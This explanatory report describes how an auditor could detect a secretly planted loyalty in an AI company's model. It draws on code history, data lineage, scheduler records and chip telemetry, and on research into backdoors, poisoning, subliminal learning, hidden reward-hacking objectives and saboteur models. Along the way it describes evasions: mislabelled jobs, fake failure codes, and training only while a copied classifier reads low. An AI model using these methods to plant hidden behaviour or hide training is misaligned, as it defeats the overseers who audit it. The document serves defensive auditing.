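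None of the commits bore Bankman-Fried's name, since he didn't write code. Wang testified that Bankman-Fried had told him several times to make sure Alameda was never liquidated, but Lopatto noted that the jury saw no record of those conversations. The four people at the centre of the case had set their Signal group chat to delete messages after a week. *The Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (Williams, Kudla and colleagues, 2024), in which federal prosecutors requested a long sentence, cites a trial exhibit for what the code did and the transcript of testimony for the claim that Bankman-Fried ordered it.

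The code did not show the flag's purpose either. The defence argued that Alameda needed the flag as a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell so that other customers can trade. Under cross-examination, Wang partly agreed that this role explained the exemption from liquidation, according to Axios' *FTX co-founder Gary Wang says SBF steered privileges given to Alameda* (2023). Singh testified that the flag had a legitimate purpose at first, and White notes in *The FTX trial, day nine* that Wang said so too. That may well have been true in July 2019. By 2022, on Wang's estimate, Alameda owed FTX about $11 billion, when FTX's revenue was about $1.5 billion. An auditor who read Singh's commit on the day he made it would have found a secret privilege that contradicted a public statement, but not a theft.

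The CFTC also alleges that in mid-2022 Singh moved about $8 billion of Alameda's debt to an account that was not readily identifiable as Alameda's. The account's notes described it as "FTX fiat old", and it had the same sort of flag and the same exemption from liquidation. An auditor searching the database for Alameda's name could easily have missed this account, but a list of every account with the flag would have included it.

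Prosecutors had a lot of help reading the repository. *After SBF 25 Years Gary Wang Gets No Jail Like Singh* (Lee, 2024) reports that one of them told the judge at Wang's sentencing that Wang "decyphered half the case for us" on his first day of cooperation. Because Wang and Singh both admitted their part in the code, nobody had to prove that Singh was behind his username. Their motives were open to attack, since both had pleaded guilty and hoped for lighter sentences. Singh also testified that Bankman-Fried had directed him to backdate revenue figures, so they might have falsified a code history too if they had thought of it. At an AI company where the engineers deny everything, an auditor would need the server's logs to establish what Singh and Wang admitted.

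### Grok's system prompt

Adding one sentence to a system prompt can change a model's answers to every user within minutes, so an auditor should examine the history of prompts as closely as the history of code. xAI has twice blamed an edit to the system prompt for the behaviour of its chatbot Grok.

In February 2025, Grok's prompt briefly instructed it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, who runs xAI, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to The Decoder, xAI said a former OpenAI employee was responsible. In May, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions on X. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company restored the earlier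 prompt and said its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented".

xAI did not name the person responsible for the May edit, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* pointed out, and it did not explain how that person got around the review. An administrator might have overridden the rule, in which case there would be a commit and a record of the override. A colleague might have approved the edit without reading it, and then the history would look entirely proper. Or somebody might have changed the prompt directly on the live service, leaving no commit at all. The exact time suggests that xAI had some log of the edit, and an auditor with access to that log and to the review records could probably have worked out which of these happened.

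Such an auditor would still have had to question people to find out whether the edit was "unauthorized". A missing approval shows only that nobody approved the edit in the system. Someone senior could still have asked for it aloud, which is how the requests that mattered at FTX were made.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub from then on, so that the public could review every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from editing prompts without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Publication has some value. Outsiders can read the instructions and see how the published wording changes. Anyone who downloads the repository also has its hashes, so xAI could not rewrite the published history later without the risk that someone would notice.

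But without access to xAI's servers, outsiders can't properly check that the published prompt is the one Grok receives. GitHub can show when xAI uploaded a file, but the text may have gone into service at a different time. If somebody made another edit and reversed it within a few hours, the public repository might never contain it. The published text also doesn't show who reviewed it inside the company. Outsiders can ask Grok to recite its instructions and compare the answer with the published version, but a model may refuse or invent some of the text, and a close match is evidence only of what one user's prompt contained at one moment.

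### Work outside the repository

The executives' fine-tune may not have needed any new code. Anyone can download a standard training program, write a page of settings and keep both on a laptop, and some commercial services will fine-tune a model for a customer who uploads only a data file. Git stores only the files that somebody adds to it, so the auditor's best chance of detecting the run may be a mismatch between the repository and another record. Many training programs write the hash of the current commit into their output and note whether the files have changed since. If a checkpoint is labelled with a commit hash that the central server has never held, the auditor has not seen all the code.

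System prompts cause a similar problem, because often no single file contains the text that the model receives. Software assembles the prompt when a request arrives, perhaps from a template, the date, the user's saved preferences and passages that apply only to certain accounts. The template may be in the repository, but the other parts usually come from databases, as Alameda's credit limit did. An auditor who finds a template with a slot for "account notes" still needs to see what fills that slot for particular accounts, such as the chief executive's.

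The best evidence is a log of the finished prompt, recorded when the model ran, if the company keeps one for the models it serves in-house. Otherwise, an engineer could try to rebuild the prompt for a particular account and date. This works only if the databases keep their old values, and many overwrite them.

### Code written by models

Singh's username was on code that Singh had written, but auditors of an AI company can no longer safely assume that the person named on code wrote it. By Anthropic's own count, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026 (*When AI builds itself*, 2026). Typically an engineer describes a task to a coding agent, which edits the files and may also make the commit. Depending on the settings, the author field might then contain the name of the engineer, the tool or a shared account. Some tools add a line to the commit message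 crediting the model, but this is ordinary text that anyone can delete.

The auditor therefore has to find out who gave the instruction, whose account pushed the commit and who approved it, since these may be three different people. AI-written code could make the auditor's work easier, because an engineer usually has to tell the agent in writing what she wants, and the tool may keep the request word for word. A request to "score answers higher when they support the chief executive" would be better evidence of purpose than anything in FTX's repository. However, the session log might be on her laptop or with an outside supplier, and it might be deleted years before the commit is.

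An engineer could also claim that the agent made the change on its own initiative. Agents do sometimes go beyond their instructions, so the auditor can't dismiss this. From the session log, the auditor could tell whether the engineer asked for the change or at least saw it before accepting it. Without the log, the auditor can rarely tell from the code whether someone intended the change. An engineer who wrote the change by hand and credited the model could make the same claim.

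Approvals also become weaker evidence when models write most of the code, because reviewers have more to read and may rely on another model to read it first. An honest reviewer could approve a two-line change to a grader without noticing it among hundreds of other lines. The auditor would find the approval on the server but would have to ask the reviewer what he had read.

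## Data lineage: tracing a model back to what trained it

The settings file for a training run names the data to read and the checkpoint to start from, but those names don't establish what the files contained. Someone can replace the text at a data location without changing the repository, and the commit history won't show it. An auditor therefore needs the model's data lineage to establish what it learned from.

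### What a complete lineage contains

An auditor can draw a model's lineage as a diagram in which each point is a file, such as a dataset or a checkpoint, and each arrow is an operation that made one file from others. The lineage is complete if the company has a record of every operation, with the hashes of its input and output files, back to the data that came from outside the company and the random numbers that the first training run started from.

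A large dataset can consist of millions of files, so engineers list them in a manifest. A good manifest gives each file's hash, size, source and date of collection, and a single hash of the manifest then identifies the whole dataset. If the auditor recomputes the hashes and they match, the files are the ones listed. But the manifest lists only the files the training run was meant to read, so the auditor also needs the training program's log, if one exists, to see which files it actually read.

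Between collection and training, programs remove duplicates, filter out bad text and rewrite some of the rest. The auditor needs to see the discarded text as well as what remained. If a filter dropped every article critical of the company's chief executive, each remaining document could be ordinary, and nobody would find the bias by reading them. The auditor can check the number of documents entering a filter, which should equal the number kept plus the number removed, and read a sample of those removed.

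Mixture weights are the shares in which a run draws on its various datasets. A small dataset with a large weight goes through the model many times:

passes through a dataset = (its weight × tokens in the run) / tokens in the dataset

For example, if a run of 50 billion tokens gives a weight of 0.1% to a dataset of 5 million tokens, the model trains on that dataset ten times. Engineers often repeat data they think is good, so this isn't suspicious in itself, but the auditor could reasonably ask why they chose to repeat these particular conversations.

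For reinforcement learning, the lineage must also include the tasks the model attempted, the exact version of each grader, and the reward settings that determined how much each grader's score counted. A grader is often itself a model with its own lineage.

OpenAI had to trace a fault through records of this kind after its models, beginning with GPT-5.1, developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* attributes the habit to a reward signal that favoured such creatures, used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, and the habit spread to other modes. In a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, OpenAI explains that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially if engineers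 reuse the model's answers as training data. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. An auditor who examined only GPT-5.5 would have had little chance of tracing the habit to a personality that OpenAI had already retired.

### Walking back from a served model

Suppose the auditor finds an unexplained model running at an internal address. The auditor hashes its weights and looks for the same hash among the stored checkpoints. A match leads to the run that saved the checkpoint, and that run's settings list its parent checkpoint, data manifest and code commit. The auditor then hashes the parent, checks it against the hash the run recorded at its start, and repeats the process for the parent's own run. The trail ends at a run that began from random weights. It can also branch,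 because engineers sometimes combine the weights of separately trained versions, and another model may have written the training data or graded the answers.

An unexplained link usually appears as a mismatch between hashes. For example, if one run ended with a checkpoint whose hash begins 4f and the next started from one whose hash begins b2, somebody changed the file in between. The change may be routine, since converting a checkpoint to another format or rounding its numbers to save memory changes its hash. The auditor can repeat the conversion on the first file and see whether it produces the second.

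If it doesn't, the auditor can subtract one set of weights from the other. Most adapters use a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Take a weight matrix W with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns. LoRA leaves W alone and learns two thin matrices, B with 4,000 rows and r columns, and A with r rows and 4,000 columns. The adapted weights are:

W′ = W + sBA

where s is a fixed scale. The number r is called the rank, and it was 16 in the adapters that Lamerton and Roger trained. If somebody merged such an adapter into the model, W′ − W will have a rank of at most 16, apart from rounding error, which means that 16 independent patterns account for all the changes. Training all the weights normally leaves a difference of much higher rank. The auditor could therefore find evidence of a small fine-tune in the weights even if the run had left no other record.

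Comparing the two checkpoints may also reveal what the missing training was about. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Julian Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The agent inferred the subject of the training data more accurately than prompting alone allowed.

All this requires both files, but companies delete intermediate checkpoints to save storage. If the earlier checkpoint is gone, the auditor has to rely on the company's description of the step, unless the company used one of the proposed methods for proving that a particular run produced particular weights. Tracing backward also covers only the lineages of the models the auditor started with. To find other models, the auditor has to list every checkpoint and adapter in storage and look for any without a recorded parent.

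### What access to training data is worth

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people can find an objective planted in a model. They trained a model to earn high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring (reward hacking) and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model, and three found it. Summarising the results, Lamerton and Roger note that direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions, while tools for reading features inside the model could recover the objective.

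Four teams are too few to show how much any one kind of access contributes. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) measured this by using an AI agent as the auditor. They collected five harmless fine-tuned models and eight that would give harmful answers under the right conditions. The training data for those eight passed ordinary content filters. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, audited each model 20 times with each set of tools and gave it a risk score. The table shows how often the agent caught the harmful models when the threshold allowed false alarms in 1% of audits of harmless ones. The last column applies those rates to the board from the earlier example, which initially thought the allegation was 20% likely to be true.

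| What the agent could use | Harmful models caught | Board's belief after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model, before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% | 19.9% |
| The training data | 23.1% | 16.3% |
| Questions and data | 20.3% | 16.8% |
| Questions, data, and safety tests adapted to what the agent found | 47.7% | 11.7% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 10.0% |

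The data helped the agent far more than the questions did, and it was most useful when the agent could act on what it read. Two of the harmful models answered dangerous requests only in a cipher. For one of them, the agent worked out the cipher from three training examples and used it to ask the original and fine-tuned versions a dangerous question. The fine-tuned version answered the question, which the original could not interpret.

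The exact percentages could easily shift, because five harmless models gave only 100 audits for each set of tools, so a 1% false alarm rate means a single false alarm. When the agent had the tools in the fourth row and the dataset summaries but could not run code, its detection rate fell to 4.2%. The ranking is more stable. If the threshold allows 5% false alarms, the agent catches 6.9% of harmful models with questions alone, 43.1% with data alone and 60.1% with everything.

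Egler and colleagues also had an advantage that the auditor in the invented case may lack. They studied customers who upload data to a developer's fine-tuning service, so the developer always has the data. An executive who hides a fine-tune will presumably try to hide its data too.

*AuditBench* gives some idea of how well an auditor would do without the training data. Human teams can't repeat an auditing exercise once they know the answer, so researchers have turned to AI agents. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported in July 2025 that such agents had uncovered hidden goals in tests. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues then built 56 versions of one open model, Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 hidden behaviours between them, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An agent investigated each model with 13 different sets of tools, none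 of which included the training data, and had ten guesses at the behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which gave the model many varied text fragments to continue.

Success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. Some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of the easiest group (documents and weaker training) and 22.2% of the hardest (conversations and stronger training). A clean behavioural test is therefore weaker evidence for some models than for others, and an auditor needs the lineage to know which kind of model they are testing.

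An auditor can also learn part of a model's lineage from its outputs. One of the *AuditBench* models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. When the agent had it write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, as users in its training data had. If a company's model keeps producing a type of conversation that appears in none of the listed datasets, the auditor has reason to think a dataset is missing from the list.

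The most encouraging result comes from *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), which tested Anthropic's own audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an AI agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so a secretly loyal model would be harder to catch.

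### A few hundred documents

Even an auditor with all the data may fail to find the part that matters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added a few documents to the training data to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger (in this case, producing gibberish after a particular phrase). The backdoor failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Success therefore depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the total. The same was true of fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made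 little difference.

The 250 planted documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the other documents were about as long, roughly one in 620,000 was planted. An auditor who read 10,000 documents at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing even one planted document, and would need to read about 1.9 million for a 95% chance. An AI monitor could read that many, but it would also have to recognise the planted document.

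The figure of 250 probably doesn't apply to a secret loyalty, which is much more complicated than gibberish after a fixed phrase. Lamerton and Roger compared the two in the same model. A fixed phrase triggered a fixed reply every time after about 900 examples, whereas the loyalty needed the full training file of about 60,000 and still did not appear every time. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data weakened a backdoor, but they did not test whether one would survive the safety training that developers normally do before release.

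Still, their result is a good reason for an auditor to search by origin before content. Someone had to add those documents, and if a manifest gives the source of every file, the auditor can sort it by who added each file and when. A small, late addition from an account that had never contributed data would stand out, even if its text looked normal. This won't work if the manifest records only large bundles, or if the planted text came in with millions of pages from the public web.

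### Data that looks innocent

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues found a case in which reading every training document would not help. They told one model, the teacher, to prefer a particular animal, such as the owl, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another model, the student, on the numbers alone, and the student acquired the preference. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues recount in *Beyond Owls* (2026) that the student acquired it only when both models came from the same base model.

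Dubiński and colleagues wanted to know whether traits more complex than a fondness for owls, such as secret loyalties, could pass from teacher to student in the same way. They didn't test a loyalty itself. In one of their experiments, the teacher answered in French if the prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's numbers answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and to none with a man's name. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess, and students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The students always showed the trait less strongly than the teacher, and the strength of the effect depended on details of the training.

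Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it vanished when they trained all of a model's weights instead of an adapter, and faded when they changed the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no prompt. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get the effect when training all the weights, though in a very small model. They also found a much weaker effect between unrelated models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, typically by about 35 percentage points. When their architectures differed, only 14% did, typically by 2.5 points.

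The condition that favours the effect would hold in the invented case, since anyone fine-tuning the company's model could use another copy of it as the teacher. Nobody has shown that a full loyalty would pass through numbers, so an auditor should treat this as a possibility, not as the most likely explanation. Other methods can also defeat a search of the data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports planted data that survived 11 defences, and recommends examining the trained model and its internals as well.

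A manifest should therefore record which model wrote each piece of synthetic data. An auditor may find nothing objectionable in a file of numbers, but if nobody can account for the model that wrote it (the teacher), the lineage has an unexplained link. If the teacher still exists, the auditor can test it directly for the trait, which should be stronger there than in the model trained on its data. Tang and colleagues add that a teacher's visible preference does not fully predict what it passes on, so the auditor would also need the teacher's training data.

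In some training methods, the student model generates the text, and the teacher model supplies only the probabilities it would give to each next token. Tang and colleagues found that preferences also pass from teacher to student this way, and with less training. All the text from such a run would be the student's, so only the settings file would show an auditor that there had been a teacher. The same file may contain the system prompt used in training. Given Nief and colleagues' results, the auditor should use that prompt when testing the student.

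### From the data to its purpose

Suppose an auditor traces the lineage of a company's main model and finds a dataset of 4,000 conversations in which an assistant speaks well of the chief executive. The hashes match, and the training log confirms that the model was trained on them. The model now defends her more readily than the previous version did, and when engineers repeat the last fine-tune without the dataset, the difference disappears. The auditor has established that the company used the data and that it had an effect, but not what anyone at the company intended.

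There are several innocent explanations. The previous model's answers may have attributed a namesake's fraud conviction to her, and the legal team asked for a correction. The communications team may have supplied press releases so that the model could answer questions about the company. Safety researchers may have written the conversations to build a loyal model for study, and somebody then added the file to the wrong manifest. Or perhaps nobody intended to praise her, and a grader that favored a warm tone selected these answers from a larger set, much as OpenAI's reward signal selected answers that mentioned goblins. The guilty explanation is that the executives wanted the model to protect her when the board asked it for advice.

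All of these explanations predict favourable text, so finding more of it would hardly help. The auditor needs records that would differ depending on which explanation is true, and can start with the conversations themselves. A correction should be accurate and mostly about the supposed conviction, with no reason to cover whether the board should replace her. A grader that scored warm text higher would have favoured other people in the data too, so the auditor should check how the same dataset treats the finance chief and the heads of rival companies. If the dataset contrasts her with other people, as Lamerton and Roger's did with their politician, somebody probably wanted the effect confined to one person. That would nearly rule out the grader as the cause, but not the safety researchers.

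The request for the data may be better evidence of its purpose than the data itself. "Correct the false claim about a conviction" and "make criticism of her seem unreasonable" are very different requests, but they could produce quite similar text. If the data was meant as a correction, there should be a complaint that predates the dataset. If an AI model wrote the conversations, its usage log may still contain the instruction it was given.

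The auditor should also find out what the team measured after training. Someone correcting an error would check that the error was gone. Someone installing a loyalty would want to know whether it worked and whether colleagues would notice, so they might run the safety team's standard tests to see if the model passed. Researchers studying loyalty would run the same tests, but they would normally have a project page, colleagues who knew about the work, and a model that was not deployed.

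Any of these records could mislead. Someone could use a genuine complaint about the false conviction as cover for adding a few hundred conversations on other subjects, so the auditor should compare successive versions of the dataset and check who added which rows. The people involved may also have had different purposes. The engineer who put the file in the manifest may have read the legal team's request, believed it and never opened the data.

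## Job schedulers and the accounting of computing time

Accounting for computing time starts from the machines, whereas tracing a model's lineage requires a known model or dataset. Every training run occupies some chips for some time, whatever its data and wherever its code is. If the auditor can work out what all the company's chips were doing, a run that nobody has mentioned should appear as unexplained chip time.

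### What a scheduler records

Slurm is a widely used open-source scheduler from the company SchedMD. SchedMD's manual for *sacct*, the command that retrieves Slurm's records, describes more than a hundred fields for each job. Slurm measures some of them itself, while others contain whatever the submitter typed.

| Field | Source of the value | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Submission, start and end times | Slurm's clock | Little, if the clock was right |
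| Machines and GPUs assigned | Slurm | What the job did with them |
| User | The account that submitted the job | Who was using that account |
| Project charged | The submitter's choice among permitted projects | Whether the job belonged to that project |
| Exit state | Slurm, partly from a code the job's own program returns | Whether a "failed" job did its work first |
| Command and working folder | Slurm's copy of what the user submitted | What the script named in the command contained |
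| Script and environment settings | Slurm's copy, if the company has turned this option on | What other files the script called |
| Container (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) | The location the submitter gave | What was at that location on the day |
| Job name, comment, workload key | Typed by the submitter | Everything |

The Slurm manual defines the workload key as an "arbitrary string", and the job name is no more reliable. The exit state can also mislead, because Slurm marks a job as failed if its program returns any code other than zero. An engineer could have a training program save its last checkpoint and then return an error, and an auditor who skips failed jobs to save time would miss that training run.

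Someone can also produce an incomplete list of jobs by accident. By default, the command covers only the period since midnight, on one cluster, and shows ordinary users only their own jobs. If Slurm has restarted a job, the command normally shows only the latest attempt. Every job can also show zero GPUs if the company has configured GPUs as a resource that jobs don't use up. The auditor should therefore watch an administrator run the query, and ask that it cover all users, clusters, dates and repeated attempts.

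According to SchedMD, administrators can edit some fields after a job ends, including the comments, the workload key and the resources used. Slurm also has a repair command for "runaway" jobs, which have stopped but still appear to be running. The command fills in the end time from other times in the record, such as the start time, so a job that ran for ten hours could appear to have taken no time.

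Other companies use their own scheduler or Kubernetes, a system for running containers. Kubernetes holds similar information about each job, including the container, the GPUs requested and free-text labels, but it is mainly for managing what is running now. It normally discards its log of events after an hour, and a finished job's entry lasts only until a person or a clean-up rule deletes it. Any longer history is in a separate logging system, if the company set one up.

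One entry in any scheduler's records can cover many pieces of work. An engineer might reserve eight GPUs for an interactive session and run several programs, or a team might reserve a thousand GPUs for a month and allocate them with its own software. The auditor then needs the team's records as well.

### Balancing the hours

For any period, the auditor can set out the company's computing time as a balance, with every term in GPU-hours:

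chips available × hours = recorded jobs + idle time + failures and maintenance + unexplained residual

Slurm can produce something close to this by itself. SchedMD describes a report that divides a cluster's time into allocated, down, planned down, idle and planned (machines held free for a job that can't start yet). But these categories should add up even if someone is hiding something, because Slurm assigns all the time it tracks to one of them. If an engineer logs in to a machine directly and starts a training run, Slurm still counts that machine as idle. If Slurm doesn't manage a machine, the report leaves it out. A residual can appear only when the auditor replaces some of Slurm's figures with those from another source.

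| Term | Where to find an independent figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips available | Asset register, suppliers' invoices and serial numbers, cloud bills | Misses machines that somebody else paid for |
| Recorded jobs | Chip telemetry (readings of a chip's power, temperature and activity); files written to storage | Busy chips may be doing something other than the recorded job |
| Idle time | Chip telemetry | Usually passes through the company's software |
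| Failures and maintenance | Repair tickets, manufacturers' records of returned chips | Seldom gives exact hours |

Storage records are useful because a different team often keeps them. A model with 70 billion parameters (individual weights) takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If somebody saved a new file of that size when no training job was on record, the auditor should be able to find it. An adapter for the same model might take up only a few hundred megabytes, which is easy to overlook.

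Electricity records, which the inspectors in South Africa also used, might lead an auditor to a building full of unlisted GPUs, but they can't account for the computing to within a few per cent. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computing a trustworthy power meter could fail to reveal. The energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls, so a little computing done wastefully can draw the same power as a lot done efficiently. From measurements on NVIDIA's A100 chips, they put the worst case at 1.16 times everything the machine could do at full speed in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work might use a faster format. An evasive schedule that they tested hid at least 0.41 times that full-speed amount.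 The worst case fell to 0.059 when the verifier had much more information and could re-run the declared work.

### What a 2% residual could contain

Suppose a company has 20,000 GPUs and the auditor examines a 30-day period, or 14.4 million GPU-hours. Recorded jobs account for 85% of this time, idle time for 7%, and failures and maintenance for 6%. The remaining 2%, or 288,000 GPU-hours, is unaccounted for.

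How much training that represents depends on how fast the chips work. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, gives the peak speed of NVIDIA's H100 as about 10^15 operations per second. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, so this example assumes 40% of it:

288,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 operations per second ≈ 4.1 × 10^23 operations

A common rule of thumb converts operations into training:

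operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction (the forward pass) takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights (the backward pass) takes about four. So 4.1 × 10^23 operations would be enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens. By Shavit's figures, this is more computing than OpenAI used for GPT-3 (3.14 × 10^23) and less than DeepMind used for Chinchilla (5.76 × 10^23).

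The table applies the same assumptions to training runs of different lengths.

| Tokens used to train the 70-billion-parameter model | GPU-hours | Share of the month's total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 29 | 0.0002% |
| 10 billion | 2,900 | 0.02% |
| 100 billion | 29,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 trillion | 292,000 | 2% |
| 15 trillion | 4.4 million | 30% |

The first row is about the size of the run the employee alleged. If Lamerton and Roger's 60,237 conversations averaged 500 tokens, three passes through them would total about 90 million tokens. Eight GPUs could process these in under four hours, using 29 GPU-hours. The whole cluster uses that much in about five seconds, and no auditor can measure idle time and repairs that precisely. Reconciling the totals can therefore expose a large run but not a small fine-tune.

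A residual of 2% can arise without a hidden run, because clocks disagree, telemetry has gaps, and engineers test new machines before adding them to the scheduler. The auditor should look at how the unexplained time is distributed. If all 20,000 GPUs have about half an hour a day unexplained, in scattered minutes, nobody could have done much training with it. If the same 400 GPUs are unexplained for the whole month, somebody may have used them for a hidden run.

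Repeating the exercise over a longer period also helps, because random errors should partly cancel out, whereas hidden use always shifts the residual in the same direction. Hidden use of 2% a month for a year would be enough to train the same model on about 12 trillion tokens. However, a measurement that is always wrong in one direction also shifts the residual consistently, as the IAEA found with the depleted uranium.

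To find a small run, the auditor would do better to compare the records machine by machine. If telemetry shows a machine's eight GPUs under heavy load from one until five in the morning while Slurm lists the machine as idle, the mismatch is obvious however small the machine's share of the cluster. This comparison will also turn up automatic health checks, which legitimately run on idle machines, so the auditor needs to know what those look like.

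### A real job under a false label

None of these checks would detect the fine-tune if it went through the scheduler as an ordinary job. The engineer who ran it for the executives could have called it "nightly-eval" and charged it to a team that runs hundreds of evaluations. The GPU-hours would then balance exactly, and 29 GPU-hours would not be unusual for an evaluation.

An auditor can test a job's label against records the submitter didn't type. An evaluation reads a checkpoint and writes a small file of scores, so if a job labeled as an evaluation also wrote an adapter, it probably trained one. The auditor can also compare the job with others of the same name and ask about unusual runs, such as a nightly evaluation that normally takes forty minutes but once took four hours. If the company kept the script, the code version and the input files, an engineer can rerun the job and check whether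 it produces the same scores. None of these checks is conclusive. A wrong label may be an honest mistake, because engineers often copy an old script and forget to change the name. Someone hiding a training run could also run the real evaluation so that the expected scores exist.

Reinforcement learning makes the labels harder to check because the model spends much of the run generating attempts at its tasks, which is the same kind of work for the chips as answering users. Generating a token takes only about a third as many operations as training on it, but it is slow because the chips have to keep fetching the weights from memory. Some systems run the generation and the weight updates on separate machines. A large job labelled "inference" (running a model without training it) could therefore be most of a training run, and the auditor can't use the factor of six to estimate the run's length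 from its GPU-hours.

The auditor may be able to distinguish machines serving users from machines generating text for reinforcement learning by the data that goes in and out of them. A machine serving users normally loads a model once and keeps it for days. In reinforcement learning, the machines that generate text have to receive new weights periodically as training changes the model. Their prompts come from a collection of tasks, and their answers go to a grader. Network and storage logs could show all of this, even if the chips' activity looks like ordinary use.

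### Shavit's proposal

Labels would matter less if the chips kept their own record of what they trained. Shavit proposed such a record in 2023 so that governments could check whether companies and other governments were following agreed rules on large training runs. Much of the research on verifying how companies use their chips builds on his work.

Under his scheme, software built into each chip would interrupt it at random moments, copy whatever part of a model's weights was in its memory, and keep a hash of the copy. The company would store a transcript of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. Inspectors would then choose chips at random, read the hashes and ask the company for the transcript that led to those weights. A company could give a job any name, but it would struggle to invent another training history that ended in the same weights. Checking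 that a transcript is genuine is itself a research problem. Governments would also track chips from the factory onward, so that nobody could build up an unlisted stock.

The number of chips to inspect depends on q, the chance that a randomly chosen chip has a copy from the run in question. For a probability p of finding at least one such chip:

chips to inspect = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

In the worked example, a run that took the whole 2% residual would occupy at least 400 of the 20,000 GPUs. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, as Shavit assumes in his examples, a chip that works on the run all month has a 95% chance of saving at least one. So q is 0.02 × 0.95, or 1.9%, and inspecting 120 chips would give a 90% chance of finding the run. The small fine-tune occupies eight chips for under four hours, so it has only about an 11% chance of leaving a copy anywhere, and even inspecting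 all 20,000 chips wouldn't raise the chance of finding it above that.

Shavit says his framework doesn't apply to small-scale training, and he accepts that fine-tuning an existing model can do serious harm. The framework was a design rather than a finished system, and many chips in use in 2023 lacked the security features it needs.

An auditor could use random sampling without the special chips, by picking recorded jobs at random and asking the company to account for each in full. If 1% of jobs had false labels, a sample of about 230 would have a 90% chance of including one. If only one job in 10,000 had a false label, the same chance would require a sample of about 23,000, or every job if the company ran fewer than that, so the auditor would need some way to decide which jobs to examine first.

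### Telling training from other work

The most practical way to check job labels at present is probably to use readings that the chips already take. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine of these readings once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They ran 162 workloads on nine types of NVIDIA GPU, including training models, running them, and unrelated work such as mining cryptocurrency. A classifier fitted to the readings distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, but wrongly flagged about 3% of the work that wasn't training. If that rate held for whole jobs, checking 10,000 jobs honestly labelled as something other than training would produce about 300 false alarms, so auditors should investigate a flagged job before concluding that it was mislabelled.

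Rahman and Tajdari then tried to defeat their own classifier with 20 families of disguise, retraining it after each round. Some of the disguises mixed training with up to 20 times as much inference, which is the closest these experiments came to reinforcement learning. The original classifier detected 52% to 60% of the runs in that round. After it was retrained on disguises other than the one being tested, it detected 87% to 100%.

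Training was hardest to detect when the person hiding it could study the classifier. That person could, for example, run a copy of the classifier and train only while the copy put the probability of training below 30%. Detection rates for new disguises of this sort ranged from 43% to 87%, and the lowest was for LoRA, the usual method for training adapters, diluted with inference. LoRA can also install a loyalty in a model with little compute. Training spread over several GPUs was much easier to detect, at 99.6% or better.

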